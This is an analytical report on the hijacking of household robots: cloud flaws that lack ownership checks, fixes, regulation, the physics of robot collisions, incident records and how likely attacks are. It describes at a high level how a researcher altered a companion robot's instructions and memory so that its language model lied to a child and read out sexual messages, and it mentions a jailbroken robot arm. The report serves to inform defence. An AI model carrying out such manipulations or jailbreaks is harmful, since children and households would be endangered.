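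The pattern makes some sense. Getting into a stranger's car is dangerous for almost any child, so developers can train a model to warn against it whatever its instructions say. Telling a child that their parents have died is cruel only if it is false, and the model could not check this because its memory had been altered, just as it could not check the position of a hand in the hot-water example. The explicit commands don't fit this explanation, because models meant for children should refuse to produce them in any context. It is unclear whether the model wrote them or the robot simply read out words that Azdoufal had supplied, in which case better training of the model would have made no difference.

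Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. That is plausible, because he could read data from all the robots and they depend on the same service. But he altered only one robot, with its owner's cooperation, and did not measure a success rate. Testing the larger claim would have meant interfering with thousands of children's toys. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, according to TechSpot.

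Among robots sold for the home, Eiliko comes closest to the full threat model. The attacker had access over the internet from any distance, and command of at least what the robot said. The safeguards were partly in the model and partly in its instructions, which he could change, so they weren't independent of him. Intent was missing because this was a test, but a real attacker might want to frighten or groom children.

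The main limit on the harm an attacker could do was Eiliko's body, which is much too small to lift a kettle or trap someone in a room. An attacker could still use it to persuade a child to do something dangerous, though the child would have to go along with it. Even hijacking a larger robot wouldn't automatically let an attacker do serious physical harm. Changing what a robot says takes only text, whereas moving its arm to a particular place takes a plan that the robot can carry out, and the arm may have force limits that no cloud service can change. But if a humanoid kept its standing instructions and world model in a service as badly protected as this one, an attacker could alter the information behind every plan it made.

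### How many robots someone actually controlled

News reports about these flaws tend to lead with the largest number available, which is usually the number of robots a researcher could see. That is different from the number that would have obeyed a command or the number that received one.

| Robot | Seen by the intruder | Open to commands | Known to have received them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs, 2024 | No figure | Those whose owners had reused a leaked password | At least 3, from a hostile intruder |
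| DJI Romo, February 2026 | Nearly 7,000 | Probably most of the same vacuums | None reported in strangers' homes |
| Shark, July 2026 | No figure | Other vacuums in the same cloud region | No figure |
| Eiliko, October 2026 | About 68,000 | About 68,000, by the researcher's estimate | 1, with its owner's consent |

Researchers could see about 75,000 Romos and Eilikos, but only four robots are known to have been commanded by someone who hacked them: three from Ecovacs and Hollister's Eiliko. There may have been more, because the Ecovacs intruders shouted, and a quieter intruder might never be noticed. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a flaw that would have let an attacker drive a small home robot around and use its camera and microphone without the owner knowing. The security laboratory Modux found the flaw, and the maker has since fixed it.

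The number of exposed robots matters because a cloud flaw lets an attacker send one order to the whole fleet, including robots whose owners have no enemies and would not have been worth targeting in person.

### Repairing the server, the robot and the account

The most direct fix is for the server to check ownership on every request, including requests to read data, and refuse any from an account that doesn't own the robot. Testing this takes little effort. A company can set up two accounts with a robot each and confirm that neither account can see or command the other's robot. DJI and Energize Lab could have run this test before selling any robots.

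An ownership check works only if the record of who owns each robot is accurate. Records can become outdated when families sell robots or couples separate, and if a service lets anyone register a robot by entering its serial number, an attacker can register someone else's. A better method is to require a new owner to press a button on the robot, which a remote attacker can't do. Pressing it should also cancel every earlier owner's access.

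Each robot should have its own key, so that a thief who takes one apart gets the key to that robot and no other. The server should also check that whoever connects to a robot owns it, because neither protection works without the other. Azdoufal's token was meant for a single vacuum, but it gave access to thousands because the server didn't check ownership.

A stronger design has the robot check each order itself instead of relying on the server. During setup, the owner's phone creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the robot. The phone uses the private key to add a digital signature to each order, and the robot uses the public key to verify it. The server just forwards the orders, so an intruder who gets past its checks, or even controls it, can only send orders that the robot rejects. This is less convenient, because every member of the household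 needs a key and has to replace it if their phone breaks.

Signatures offer less protection when the planner runs in the cloud. The owner can sign "clear the table", but the server works out the individual steps, and an intruder on the server could change them. The robot could still require a recently signed request before accepting any steps, and reject types of steps the request doesn't need. Eiliko's memory would need separate protection, for instance being stored on the robot.

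Ecovacs needed protection against stolen passwords. A service can require a second proof of identity, such as a code on the owner's phone, when someone logs in from a new device. It can also refuse passwords known to have leaked, and cancel all existing logins when an owner changes the password. The robot itself should check PINs. Credential theft is also common outside robotics. Lichtenberg cites a survey by Thales, which sells security products. Among surveyed organizations that had suffered cloud attacks, 67% named credential theft as a technique used against their cloud management systems.

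Fixing a flaw on the server protects every robot at once, as Unitree's fix did, but a firmware update reaches only robots that are switched on, connected and still supported by the company. The update service can change every robot in a fleet, so robots should install only software that carries the maker's digital signature, and the maker should keep the signing key off the servers that distribute updates. Otherwise an intruder on those servers could get root access to the whole fleet.

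Storing less data, and encrypting what is kept, limits the damage when other defences fail. A companion robot may need to remember a child's name and favourite dinosaur, but it has little need for a searchable archive of everything the child has ever said. If Energize Lab had deleted conversations after a few days, Azdoufal would have found far fewer than 13 million. Shark vacuums need the Wi-Fi password, but they didn't need to store it unencrypted.

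Local processing goes further by keeping the data and the decisions in the home. A vacuum can build its map and avoid chair legs without sending pictures anywhere, and it can accept steering commands only from a phone on the same Wi-Fi. The largest language models won't run on a home robot, but a smaller one could handle routine requests and send the rest to the cloud. Local processing doesn't stop Bluetooth attacks or an intruder already on the home network, but it forces an attacker to target homes one at a time.

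Owners have fewer options. Modern Robotics & A.I. recommends installing updates and putting smart devices on their own Wi-Fi network. Neither would have stopped Azdoufal from reaching a Romo or an Eiliko, because the flaw was on the maker's server and the robot would still have been connected to it. A separate network does help protect the family's computers if a vacuum leaks its Wi-Fi password or an intruder gets root access to it. Disconnecting a robot from the internet when nobody needs its online features is more effective, if the robot still works without them.

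### What the law requires

Most of these defences have long been recommended, and governments have begun to require some of them. The rules below apply to connected products in general, including robots. The EU regulates the physical safety of robots separately, in its Machinery Regulation.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | January 1, 2020 | "Reasonable" security features; no shared default password |
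| UK product security regime | April 29, 2024 | No shared default password; a contact for reporting flaws; a published end date for updates |
| EU Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity requirements | August 1, 2025 | Protection of networks and personal data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | September 11, 2026 | Rapid reports of exploited flaws and serious incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 11, 2027 | Access control, updates, data minimisation and more |

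The Cyber Resilience Act is the most demanding of these. It requires makers to protect products against unauthorized access, process only the data a product needs, and ship products without known exploitable flaws. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

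The Act's most useful provision for robots may be its definition of a product, which includes the maker's cloud service if the maker is responsible for the service and the product needs it for one of its functions. Without this definition, a company could comply by selling a well-secured vacuum, even if the vacuum connected to a server that never checks ownership. The Act also puts internet-connected toys that talk or film in a stricter category. Their makers must either follow recognised standards in full or have an outside body assess the product. A robot like Eiliko would probably fall into that category if sold in the EU as a toy.

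Only the reporting duties apply so far, including for products already on the market. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Flaws that a researcher finds and reports in good faith are exempt, so the discoveries at DJI, Shark and Energize Lab wouldn't have triggered these duties by themselves, though a case like the Ecovacs hijackings might. The EU's data protection law has a separate 72-hour rule for breaches of personal data, which may apply when a stranger reads a family's conversations, whatever the stranger's motives.

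The UK's rules are much narrower. Which? argued that the flaw in the Ebo Air showed the need for product security legislation. Britain now has such legislation, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, but a company could meet all three of its main requirements and still let one account command every robot it has sold. The ban on shared default passwords wouldn't have stopped the Ecovacs intruders, because owners had chosen the passwords themselves. Companies must also say how long they will provide updates, but they can choose a short period.

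The United States has no general federal law that sets security requirements for consumer robots. Its Cyber Trust Mark, a label for secure connected devices, is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, usually after something has gone wrong. It has more specific powers over children's data. Since April 2026, companies covered by its revised children's privacy rule have had to run a written security programme, and they may not keep children's personal information indefinitely. The rule covers services aimed at children under 13 and services that know they are collecting data from children under 13. Energize Lab's own profiles recorded users' ages, so the company would have difficulty arguing that it didn't know.

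A missing ownership check could violate California's "reasonable" security requirement, since it is hard to defend a service that lets strangers control other people's robots. However, the law doesn't mention such checks, and only public prosecutors can enforce it.

No rule in the table that explicitly covers access control for both the robot and its cloud service will be fully in force before December 2027. Even then, the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties won't apply to robots placed on the EU market earlier, unless their makers substantially modify them. A robot vacuum bought this Christmas could still be in use in 2031 without ever having been subject to those duties.

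## What a hijacked robot could do in a home

Capability, the third condition for harm, is what a stranger can do with a household robot after taking control of it. It depends on what the robot can sense, say, move and hold, and on what is around it. A companion toy can frighten a child but can't knock anyone over, while a humanoid can break a bone just by falling on someone.

In the table below, "demonstrated" means that researchers or real intruders made a robot of that kind perform the action, "accident" means that one did it without an attacker, and "inferred" means only that the robot's body seems capable of it.

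| Robot | Sense | Speak | Move | Grip and carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Live video and floor plans (demonstrated) | Shouted abuse (demonstrated) | Chasing a pet (demonstrated); tripping someone (inferred) | Few have an arm; leaving objects in the way (inferred) |
| Companion toy | Private conversations (demonstrated) | Lies and sexual messages (demonstrated) | Startling someone (inferred) | Usually nothing |
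| Robot dog | Spying on people (demonstrated) | Threats or false messages (inferred) | Walking into a person, blocking an exit (demonstrated); trampling a small animal (inferred) | Delivering a supposed bomb (demonstrated) |
| Humanoid | Live video (demonstrated) | Control of the speaker (demonstrated) | Punching a dummy (demonstrated); kicking people and falling on them (accident) | Pinched hands, dropped objects, injuries from tools (accident); deliberate burns, cuts, fire or flooding (inferred) |

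Hostile intruders have so far used robots that are common in homes, mainly to watch, shout and chase. The worst physical harms, listed in the bottom row of the table, involve robots that hardly any family owns.

The trampling entry comes from an owner's worry. Posch describes how Benn Jordan wanted a Unitree robot dog to guard his chickens but gave up the plan because the dog's lidar, mounted under its head, misses much of what is behind and around it. A hijacker steering such a dog might accidentally hurt a pet.

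### The energy in a bump and a fall

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A typical robot vacuum, weighing 4 kilograms and moving at 0.3 metres per second, has 0.18 joules. Unitree says its basic G1 humanoid weighs about 35 kilograms and has a top speed of 2 metres per second. At half that speed, it has 17.5 joules, nearly a hundred times as much as the vacuum.

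A fall releases much more energy, equal to the robot's weight times the distance its centre of mass drops. A G1 whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres releases about 206 joules, roughly as much as a 10-kilogram box falling two metres.

| Robot | Mass | Movement | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 4 kg | Driving at 0.3 m/s | 0.18 J |
| Humanoid | 35 kg | Walking at 1 m/s | 17.5 J |
| Robot dog | 15 kg | Running at 2.5 m/s | 47 J |
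| Humanoid | 35 kg | Moving at 2 m/s | 70 J |
| Humanoid | 35 kg | Falling 0.6 m | 206 J |

*Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes tests in which a 200-kilogram mobile robot, moving at 2 and 6 kilometres per hour, hit a child dummy fixed to a wall. The robot's kinetic energy was about 31 joules at the lower speed and 278 joules at the higher. A small humanoid's fall is closer in energy to the faster test, although only part of that energy would reach a person underneath.

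How badly a collision hurts depends on both the energy and how quickly the robot stops, because the average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) limits a care robot to 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen, or 35% of published limits for the onset of pain. By those published limits, pain begins at about 100 newtons on the arm and 60 on the abdomen.

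If the vacuum's bumper gives by one centimetre, the average force is 18 newtons, well below either limit. If the humanoid walks into a child who is standing against a wall, and padding and flesh give by two centimetres, the average force is 875 newtons. If the child weighs 18 kilograms and is free to move backwards, only about a third of the energy goes into compressing the padding and flesh, and the force falls to about 300 newtons. These two figures for the humanoid are rough estimates, since its joints would absorb some of the energy, but both are far above the level at which pain begins. A painful collision doesn't necessarily cause serious injury, and the child might come away with only a bruise.

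Hitting the ground may injure a person more than the robot's initial impact. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites an analysis that predicted severe head injuries when a person hits the ground after a robot knocks them down. The vacuum could also cause a fall by tripping someone. When a 70-kilogram adult trips and their centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly 3,000 times the moving vacuum's kinetic energy. If the vacuum itself fell down a 2.7-metre flight of stairs, it would release about 106 joules over several bounces.

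### Small contact areas and steady pressure

The same force does more damage when it acts on a smaller area. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, reports that a robot's permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so a robot that touches someone with half the area must move at half the speed. The permissible speed also depends on which part of the body the robot touches. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) covers only the hand and fingers, uses pig tissue in place of human tissue, and includes contact that shears the skin as well as contact that presses on it.

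*GentleHumanoid* (2025) trained a humanoid to hug people and handle balloons while limiting its force to between 5 and 15 newtons. Even if all 15 newtons act on a patch half a centimetre on each side, the pressure is 60 newtons per square centimetre, half the level at which pain begins on the chest. But if the robot is holding something sharp and the contact area is one square millimetre, the same force produces 1,500 newtons per square centimetre, so a robot that stays within the limit can still cause a serious cut.

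Kinetic energy also doesn't measure steady pressure. A gripper that closes slowly has almost no kinetic energy, but its motor can keep squeezing as long as it has power. A robot can therefore pinch or trap someone at speeds that would make a collision harmless.

Soft coverings reduce the pressure of impacts. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) measured the pressure on the surface of a PM01 humanoid as it hit the ground after being made to slip, trip and lose power. Without pads, pressure exceeded 10 megapascals over 674.8 square centimetres, about 6% of the robot's surface. Pads reduced that area to 142.6 square centimetres, or 1.3%. Ten megapascals is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than eight times the pain limit for the chest. If the robot fell on a person, the peak pressures would be lower because a body is softer than a floor and would spread the load,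 but the total energy of the fall would be the same.

### Kicked at a museum

A Unitree humanoid performing martial arts at a science museum in Hubei, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The museum's operator settled with her family, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

Humanoids hurt other children that year. In March, the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) described a humanoid in a shopping mall that failed to detect a child, struck the child's face with its arm and carried on dancing. On June 1, a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Xinjiang. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and was performing near children without clear barriers. The cause of the kick is unknown.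 The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) cites a report that the boy wasn't seriously hurt. In Chengdu, a humanoid collided with an older spectator and injured them, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).

None of these accidents happened in a home, and no report describes any of them as a hijack. The robots were also doing kicks and dances, which are more dangerous than a chore such as folding towels. The OECD's summaries are AI-generated, so some details may be wrong. Still, the museum case shows that a humanoid already on sale can seriously injure a small child with a single movement, which the arithmetic alone left open.

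Radio interference can also cause unwanted contact. At a university sports event in Xi'an, a dancing humanoid unexpectedly hugged a student, who wasn't hurt. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes the hug to signals from drones. Nobody was trying to control the robot, but an outside signal can change a robot's movements even if it doesn't let anyone usefully command it.

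*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto a person were the most common, at 18 (14.3%), followed by 15 strikes with an arm or torso (11.9%). Another 10 involved a swinging leg. These three types make up about a third of the total. Almost another third involved handling objects: 12 cases of crushing or pinching at a handover, 11 dropped objects, 9 injuries or other harm from tools, and 8 cases of the robot becoming unstable while carrying something with a person.

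Those figures don't give the risk per hour of use, because nobody has counted the hours in which nothing went wrong. They are more useful for showing what a humanoid's body can do when control fails. An attacker might make a robot do many of the same things on purpose, and could choose when.

A hijacked robot could also damage property. Humanoids crashed into barriers and thrashed about during preparations for robotics events in Beijing in August, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). Similar movements could do more damage in a living room, which has more breakable things in it than a running track.

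### The lawsuit over Figure's robots

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025, claiming that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He has more than 20 years of experience in robot safety, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

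In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports Gruendel's allegation that the Figure 02 moved at "super-human speed" during impact tests and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in its stainless-steel door.

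The two force figures are hard to reconcile without knowing which pain limit Gruendel used. Twenty times the limits for the arm or abdomen would be 1,200 to 2,000 newtons. Laboratory tests have generally found that it takes thousands of newtons to fracture an adult skull, and twice that force would be well above 2,000. Gruendel may have used a higher pain limit, since limits vary by body part and are higher for brief impacts, or the figures may come from different tests. In its summary of the complaint, the law firm DDG goes further than Landymore and describes forces "far exceeding" those needed for a fracture.

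Landymore also reports Gruendel's complaints about management. Gruendel claims that weekly safety meetings eventually became quarterly, that the chief engineer gutted a safety plan the company had shown to investors, and that a safety feature was removed from the robot because the same engineer disliked how it looked. If true, the last claim matters for hijacking too, because a safeguard can't stop an attacker once the maker has removed it.

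Figure denies all this. A spokesperson said that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The published accounts of the case report no court findings, so the skull-fracture claim remains one engineer's estimate. He had access to the robot and a professional reason to test it, but he also has an interest in winning his lawsuit.

The suit is only indirect evidence about the Figure 03, the model that Figure now intends for homes, which has soft materials and a protected battery. In September 2026 the company melted down most of its Figure 02s to protect hardware details, so an outside laboratory would now have trouble repeating Gruendel's tests. Published impact test results for the Figure 03 would be more useful to a family than the outcome of the case.

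### Why a kitchen is harder than a factory

A strong industrial robot typically works behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it. The people nearby have had training, and the robot handles the same few objects all day. These arrangements protect workers whether the robot is faulty or hijacked. A home robot works beside people who have had no training, including some who can't understand a warning.

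Ordinary objects can become dangerous depending on who is nearby. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of a robot putting a can on a table in a kindergarten. Two centimetres from the edge would be enough in an empty room, but a running child could bump the table and knock the can off, so the suggested rule is to leave at least ten centimetres. In a home, an attacker could injure someone by making the robot leave a pan of hot oil too close to the edge, without the robot doing anything that looked violent.

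Older people are more likely to break a bone in a fall, and the evidence on them is less precise. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* notes that impact studies using the bodies of older adults produce much wider ranges of estimated injury risk than studies using those of younger adults. Makers of care robots therefore have less precise injury data for older adults, who would spend the most time with the robots.

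Homes also have stairs, open flames and rooms where people sleep. Someone living alone may have nobody to switch the robot off or call an ambulance. A scald can't be undone the way a company can restore a hacked account in minutes. Feng and colleagues observe that a robot's physical actions are typically irreversible, so they treat recovery after a failure as a separate requirement from avoiding one.

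### The people who are allowed to watch

A robot that depends on a remote human operator creates a privacy risk even when nobody has hacked it. The operator has to see clearly to pick up a cup, so the maker can't keep the camera images inside the home, as it could with a robot vacuum. An operator tidying a bedroom may see medicines, letters or a person getting dressed. The owner may have agreed to this, but guests and children usually haven't.

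The number of people who see inside a home depends on how the company assigns the work. Suppose a company has 100 operators and picks one at random for each daily session. About 26 of them would see the same home within a month, and nearly all of them would within a year. Assigning each household a small, fixed team would reduce this number with little loss of privacy elsewhere, but it would make staffing harder.

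Recordings of operators' sessions could expose the family to many more people than the live sessions do. Companies have a reason to keep them, because such data is valuable for training robots. Figure expects to spend $1 billion in a year on a platform that collects data from people wearing sensors as they work. A company that keeps its operators' sessions for training has to protect a video archive of its customers' homes. The Eiliko case showed what a badly protected archive of conversations can reveal.

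A dishonest operator, or an intruder using a stolen operator account, can control the robot's hands as well as see through its cameras. Owners could approve each session, put some rooms off limits and have software blur people's faces. Blurring can't hide where people are, because the operator has to see that to avoid hitting them. A light wired to the camera, so that no software can turn it off while the camera is on, would show owners when someone might be watching.

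A human operator can also make the robot safer, since a person may notice a toddler that the software has missed. But if the pictures and commands take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel, a robot hand moving at one metre per second covers 20 centimetres before the operator's response reaches it. Accidents can also happen under human control. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a G1 that kicked and hurt an engineer while copying a person's movements in real time.

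### Too weak or too clumsy?

Nearly every robot now in a home is too weak to do much physical harm, even if someone hijacks it. A typical robot vacuum can't hurt a healthy adult by driving into them. Its main physical danger is that someone will trip over it, which can also happen with a vacuum that nobody has hacked. Robot lawn mowers are an exception because of their blades.

The humanoids are not weak, though. The Figure 02 could carry up to 25 kilograms, and the Figure 03 climbed a short ladder in August 2026. Clumsiness is a bigger limitation, and an attacker who wanted a particular result in a cluttered kitchen would often fail to get it. Figure's robots often left chores unfinished in unfamiliar homes, and the jailbroken arm in the Blindfold experiment failed at some of its harmful tasks.

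A robot's clumsiness protects people only from harms that take skill. To put a plate in a dishwasher, a robot must get a long series of movements right, but it can injure someone by getting one movement wrong or by falling over. A clumsy robot is therefore more dangerous to anyone standing near it. The software's clumsiness also doesn't limit an intruder who takes over a remote operator's controls, because the intruder then supplies the skill.

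The objection is also likely to weaken over a robot's lifetime. Its motors and weight are fixed when the family buys it, but software updates can add new skills. A maker that relies on the robot's lack of skill to keep people safe would have to reassess the risk with every update, so it makes more sense to design the safeguards for the strongest and fastest movements the body can make.

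## How likely an attack on a home is

Nobody knows how often people hijack household robots, because nobody systematically counts the attempts. Strangers have maliciously taken over robots in at least three homes, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no confirmed case of a hijacked household robot physically injuring someone. Few homes have ever had a robot strong enough to cause a serious injury, so such injuries would be rare even if many people wanted to cause them.

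### Attacks, demonstrations and malfunctions

The clearest malicious cases are still the Ecovacs hijackings, which all happened within a week in May 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Digital Trends reported that the attacks didn't seem to be part of a larger scheme, so they look more like pranks or harassment than organised crime.

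There may have been other attacks. In February 2026 the Moscow newspaper Вечерняя Москва reported that hackers had started breaking into robot vacuums to reach other devices in the home. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Smart Vacuum Cleaners to Access Home Networks and Personal Data* (2026) lists this as an incident, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of that one article, so it doesn't confirm the report. If the newspaper is right, the hackers wanted personal data and used the vacuums only to get access to it.

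Several other widely reported cases weren't malicious attacks on homes:

| Case | What happened | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1, 2025 | A humanoid moved violently and endangered workers | Malfunction during testing |
| DJI Romo, February 2026 | An owner gained access to thousands of vacuums | Discovery that he reported |
| Yarbo mowers, May 2026 | A researcher lay in the path of a hacked mower | Demonstration |
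| Russian electronics shop, September 2026 | A humanoid became aggressive after someone pushed it | Unexplained, with no report of a hijacking |
| MuTRAP, October 2026 | A robot arm cut a toy hand with a toy knife | Laboratory test |

Headlines and incident databases can make tests look like attacks. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the test on the toy hand as a robot "turning hostile". The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) lists physical injury as a harm, but the physical harm it describes is the danger to the researcher in the mower's path. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate the risk. The Russian case is harder to classify because the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) leaves open whether the humanoid was acting autonomously or under remote control. Remote control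 by someone working for the shop wouldn't be a hijacking.

Real attacks can also go unrecognized. Someone hurt by a hijacked mower would probably blame a fault and might have no way to find out otherwise. Intrusions that have no visible effect are even harder to notice. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined a mower company's server for a study published in March 2026, they found that an outside connection had downloaded about 725 megabytes over 49 days. They didn't establish who was behind the connection, and it may have been legitimate.

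### What 255 published flaws can show

Counts of security flaws say more about opportunity than about attacks. On December 2, 2026, a group called the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to November 16 and included 255 records specific to robots:

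| Finding | Records | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Evidence confirms a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The group judged that the flaw could have serious physical effects | 81 | 31.8% |

A family would most want to know how many flaws are easy to reach, physically dangerous and still open, but that number can't be worked out from these totals. Multiplying the shares gives about 27 records, which would be a fair estimate only if the three properties were unrelated. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 81, because the 167 might include all of the 81 dangerous flaws or none of them.

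The other 128 records, about half of the total, lack confirmed evidence of a fix, but makers may have fixed some of these flaws on their servers without publishing the details. Fixes were confirmed for 90% of the flaws in AI software, perhaps partly because many of those repairs appear in public code. An attack "over a network" can't always be carried out from another country, since the attacker may first have to join the robot's own Wi-Fi.

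The records aren't a random sample of robots or flaws, because researchers choose machines they can afford and find interesting, and they are more likely to publish a serious flaw than a dull one. A flaw in a robot vacuum that a million families own counts as one record, the same as a flaw in a laboratory robot. Some flaws may never get a record. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request standard public identifiers for the 38 flaws in their March study, so a database built from those identifiers would miss them.

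The figure of 81 needs the most caution because it is the group's own judgement of what might happen, not a count of proven attacks. The security company VicOne, which sells protection for robots, helped build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but researchers from VicOne's own laboratory organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village, according to a listing on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but an outsider can check whether a flaw needs a login much more easily than whether it could seriously hurt someone.

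### Seven hours instead of 33

If AI makes flaws easier to find, past attacks will be a poor guide to future ones. The most direct evidence of this in robots comes from the March study, in which an AI agent found 38 flaws in a mower, a window cleaner and an exoskeleton. The work took about seven hours in total, or roughly three if three agents worked at once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours.

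That makes the agent nearly five times as fast, but the comparison is rough because the times weren't controlled measurements and the 33 hours are an estimate. An independent human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. If people had needed five hours for each of the three products, they would have taken 15 hours in total, and the agent would have been only about twice as fast. The agent could save more labour than time, though, because several specialists may share a human assessment.

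Robot security professionals helped run the study, so it shows that AI can save experts time, but it doesn't test whether a beginner would get the same results. Two of the exoskeleton flaws came from reading the app's code, and nobody confirmed them with a working attack. The researchers rated the flaws' severity themselves. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, and they say the company's existing defence product should evolve to use AI.

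Attackers can use known flaws that haven't been fixed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which AI systems automatically reproduced working attacks for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. Those flaws weren't specific to robots, and an attacker who breaks into a robot's software still has to make the robot move in a harmful way to hurt anyone. But cheap, automated attacks may increase the number of people willing to try, as well as the number who can, because someone might spend an evening on a prank that wouldn't be worth a month of work to them.

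Makers can use the same tools, and they own the code. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a test from December 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models, given a codebase and no hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. A robot maker could run such a search before selling a robot. This helps owners only if the maker then fixes the bugs it finds, and the exoskeleton's maker wouldn't even accept reports from outsiders.

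### Money, grudges and former partners

Sceptics reasonably argue that a criminal earns nothing by making a stranger's robot break a mug. The information that robots collect is worth more, and criminals can use it without making the robot move. TechSpot points out that profiles like Eiliko's could help attackers choose and manipulate scam victims.

An attacker who controls a robot's movements might profit through extortion. Researchers have built experimental ransomware for robots, including Akerbeltz, a 2020 demonstration against industrial arms. A family probably wouldn't pay more to recover a vacuum than a new one costs, but a company might pay a great deal to stop someone misusing every robot it has sold. In the March study, all of one company's mowers shared the same login details, which could be used to send commands to any of the 267 connected machines. There is no confirmed case of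 anyone extorting a home robot maker this way.

Sceptics also argue that anyone who wants to hurt a particular person has easier ways to do it. Research on domestic abuse partly supports them. *Spy-oT*, a 2025 study, asked participants with varied technical skills to look for ways to misuse home devices, and they all concentrated on non-technical methods. *Abuse Vectors* identified 32 kinds of smart device that have been used to spy on or harass people the abuser knows. It sorted the methods into covert spying, unauthorized access, repurposing a device and using it as intended. Its evidence came from web pages found through Google, so it shows the variety of abuse but not how common each kind is.

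However, abusers who don't need to hack anything are a reason to worry more about homes. Fox Rothschild (2026), a law firm, describes the New Jersey case *S.H.H. v. M.A.D.*, in which a wife had exclusive possession of the marital home during a divorce. Her husband, who wasn't allowed to enter, flew a drone over the house and remotely locked her laptop. An expert concluded that someone had used the husband's own username and password, according to JD Supra's *Flying a Drone Over Your Spouse's Home and Remotely Locking her Computer*. The husband denied remote access, then admitted under cross-examination that he had locked the laptop. The trial court found stalking and harassment and issued a restraining order, which an appeals court upheld on January 29, 2026.

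The case didn't involve a household robot, but if one had still been linked to the husband's account, he could have accessed and commanded it without any technical skill. He would also have known where the stairs were and when his wife was home. The argument that attackers have easier methods is weak for someone in his position, because a court order makes it harder to hurt the victim directly, while he could use a robot from a distance and make the attack look like a malfunction. *Spy-oT* identifies access control and logging as the features that most need redesigning to protect against domestic abuse. A robot could, for example, show everyone in the home which accounts can command it and when each one last did, but an abuser could also use such a log to monitor a partner.

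Sceptics also argue that makers repair the flaws. Dallas Express found no reports of widespread misuse of the Romo flaw, which DJI fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark's repair was in place by July 20 and that there was no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Unitree released firmware in September that reportedly blocks the UniBLEed attack, though the researcher who discovered the attack hasn't tested the repair. Modern Robotics & A.I. concludes that the practical risk to most British households is small. That is reasonable for the robots they own now, but it depends on makers finding flaws before attackers do and fixing them properly. Makers' assurances aren't always reliable. PC Gamer reports that after Ecovacs had played down the danger, journalists from the Australian broadcaster ABC got into the camera and microphone of one of its vacuums over Bluetooth, using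 a smartphone and some help from a researcher.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* is much more pessimistic and calls a major physical incident involving a hacked or misused robot "almost certain" within a decade. But an attack that stopped a robotic factory, or a spy who used a robot to map a secret site, would fulfill that forecast, so it is weak evidence about the risk to homes. Recorded Future also sells information about such threats. On present evidence, a family has more reason to worry about a former partner who can still log in to the robot than about a stranger who wants to injure them.

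### One flaw in every home

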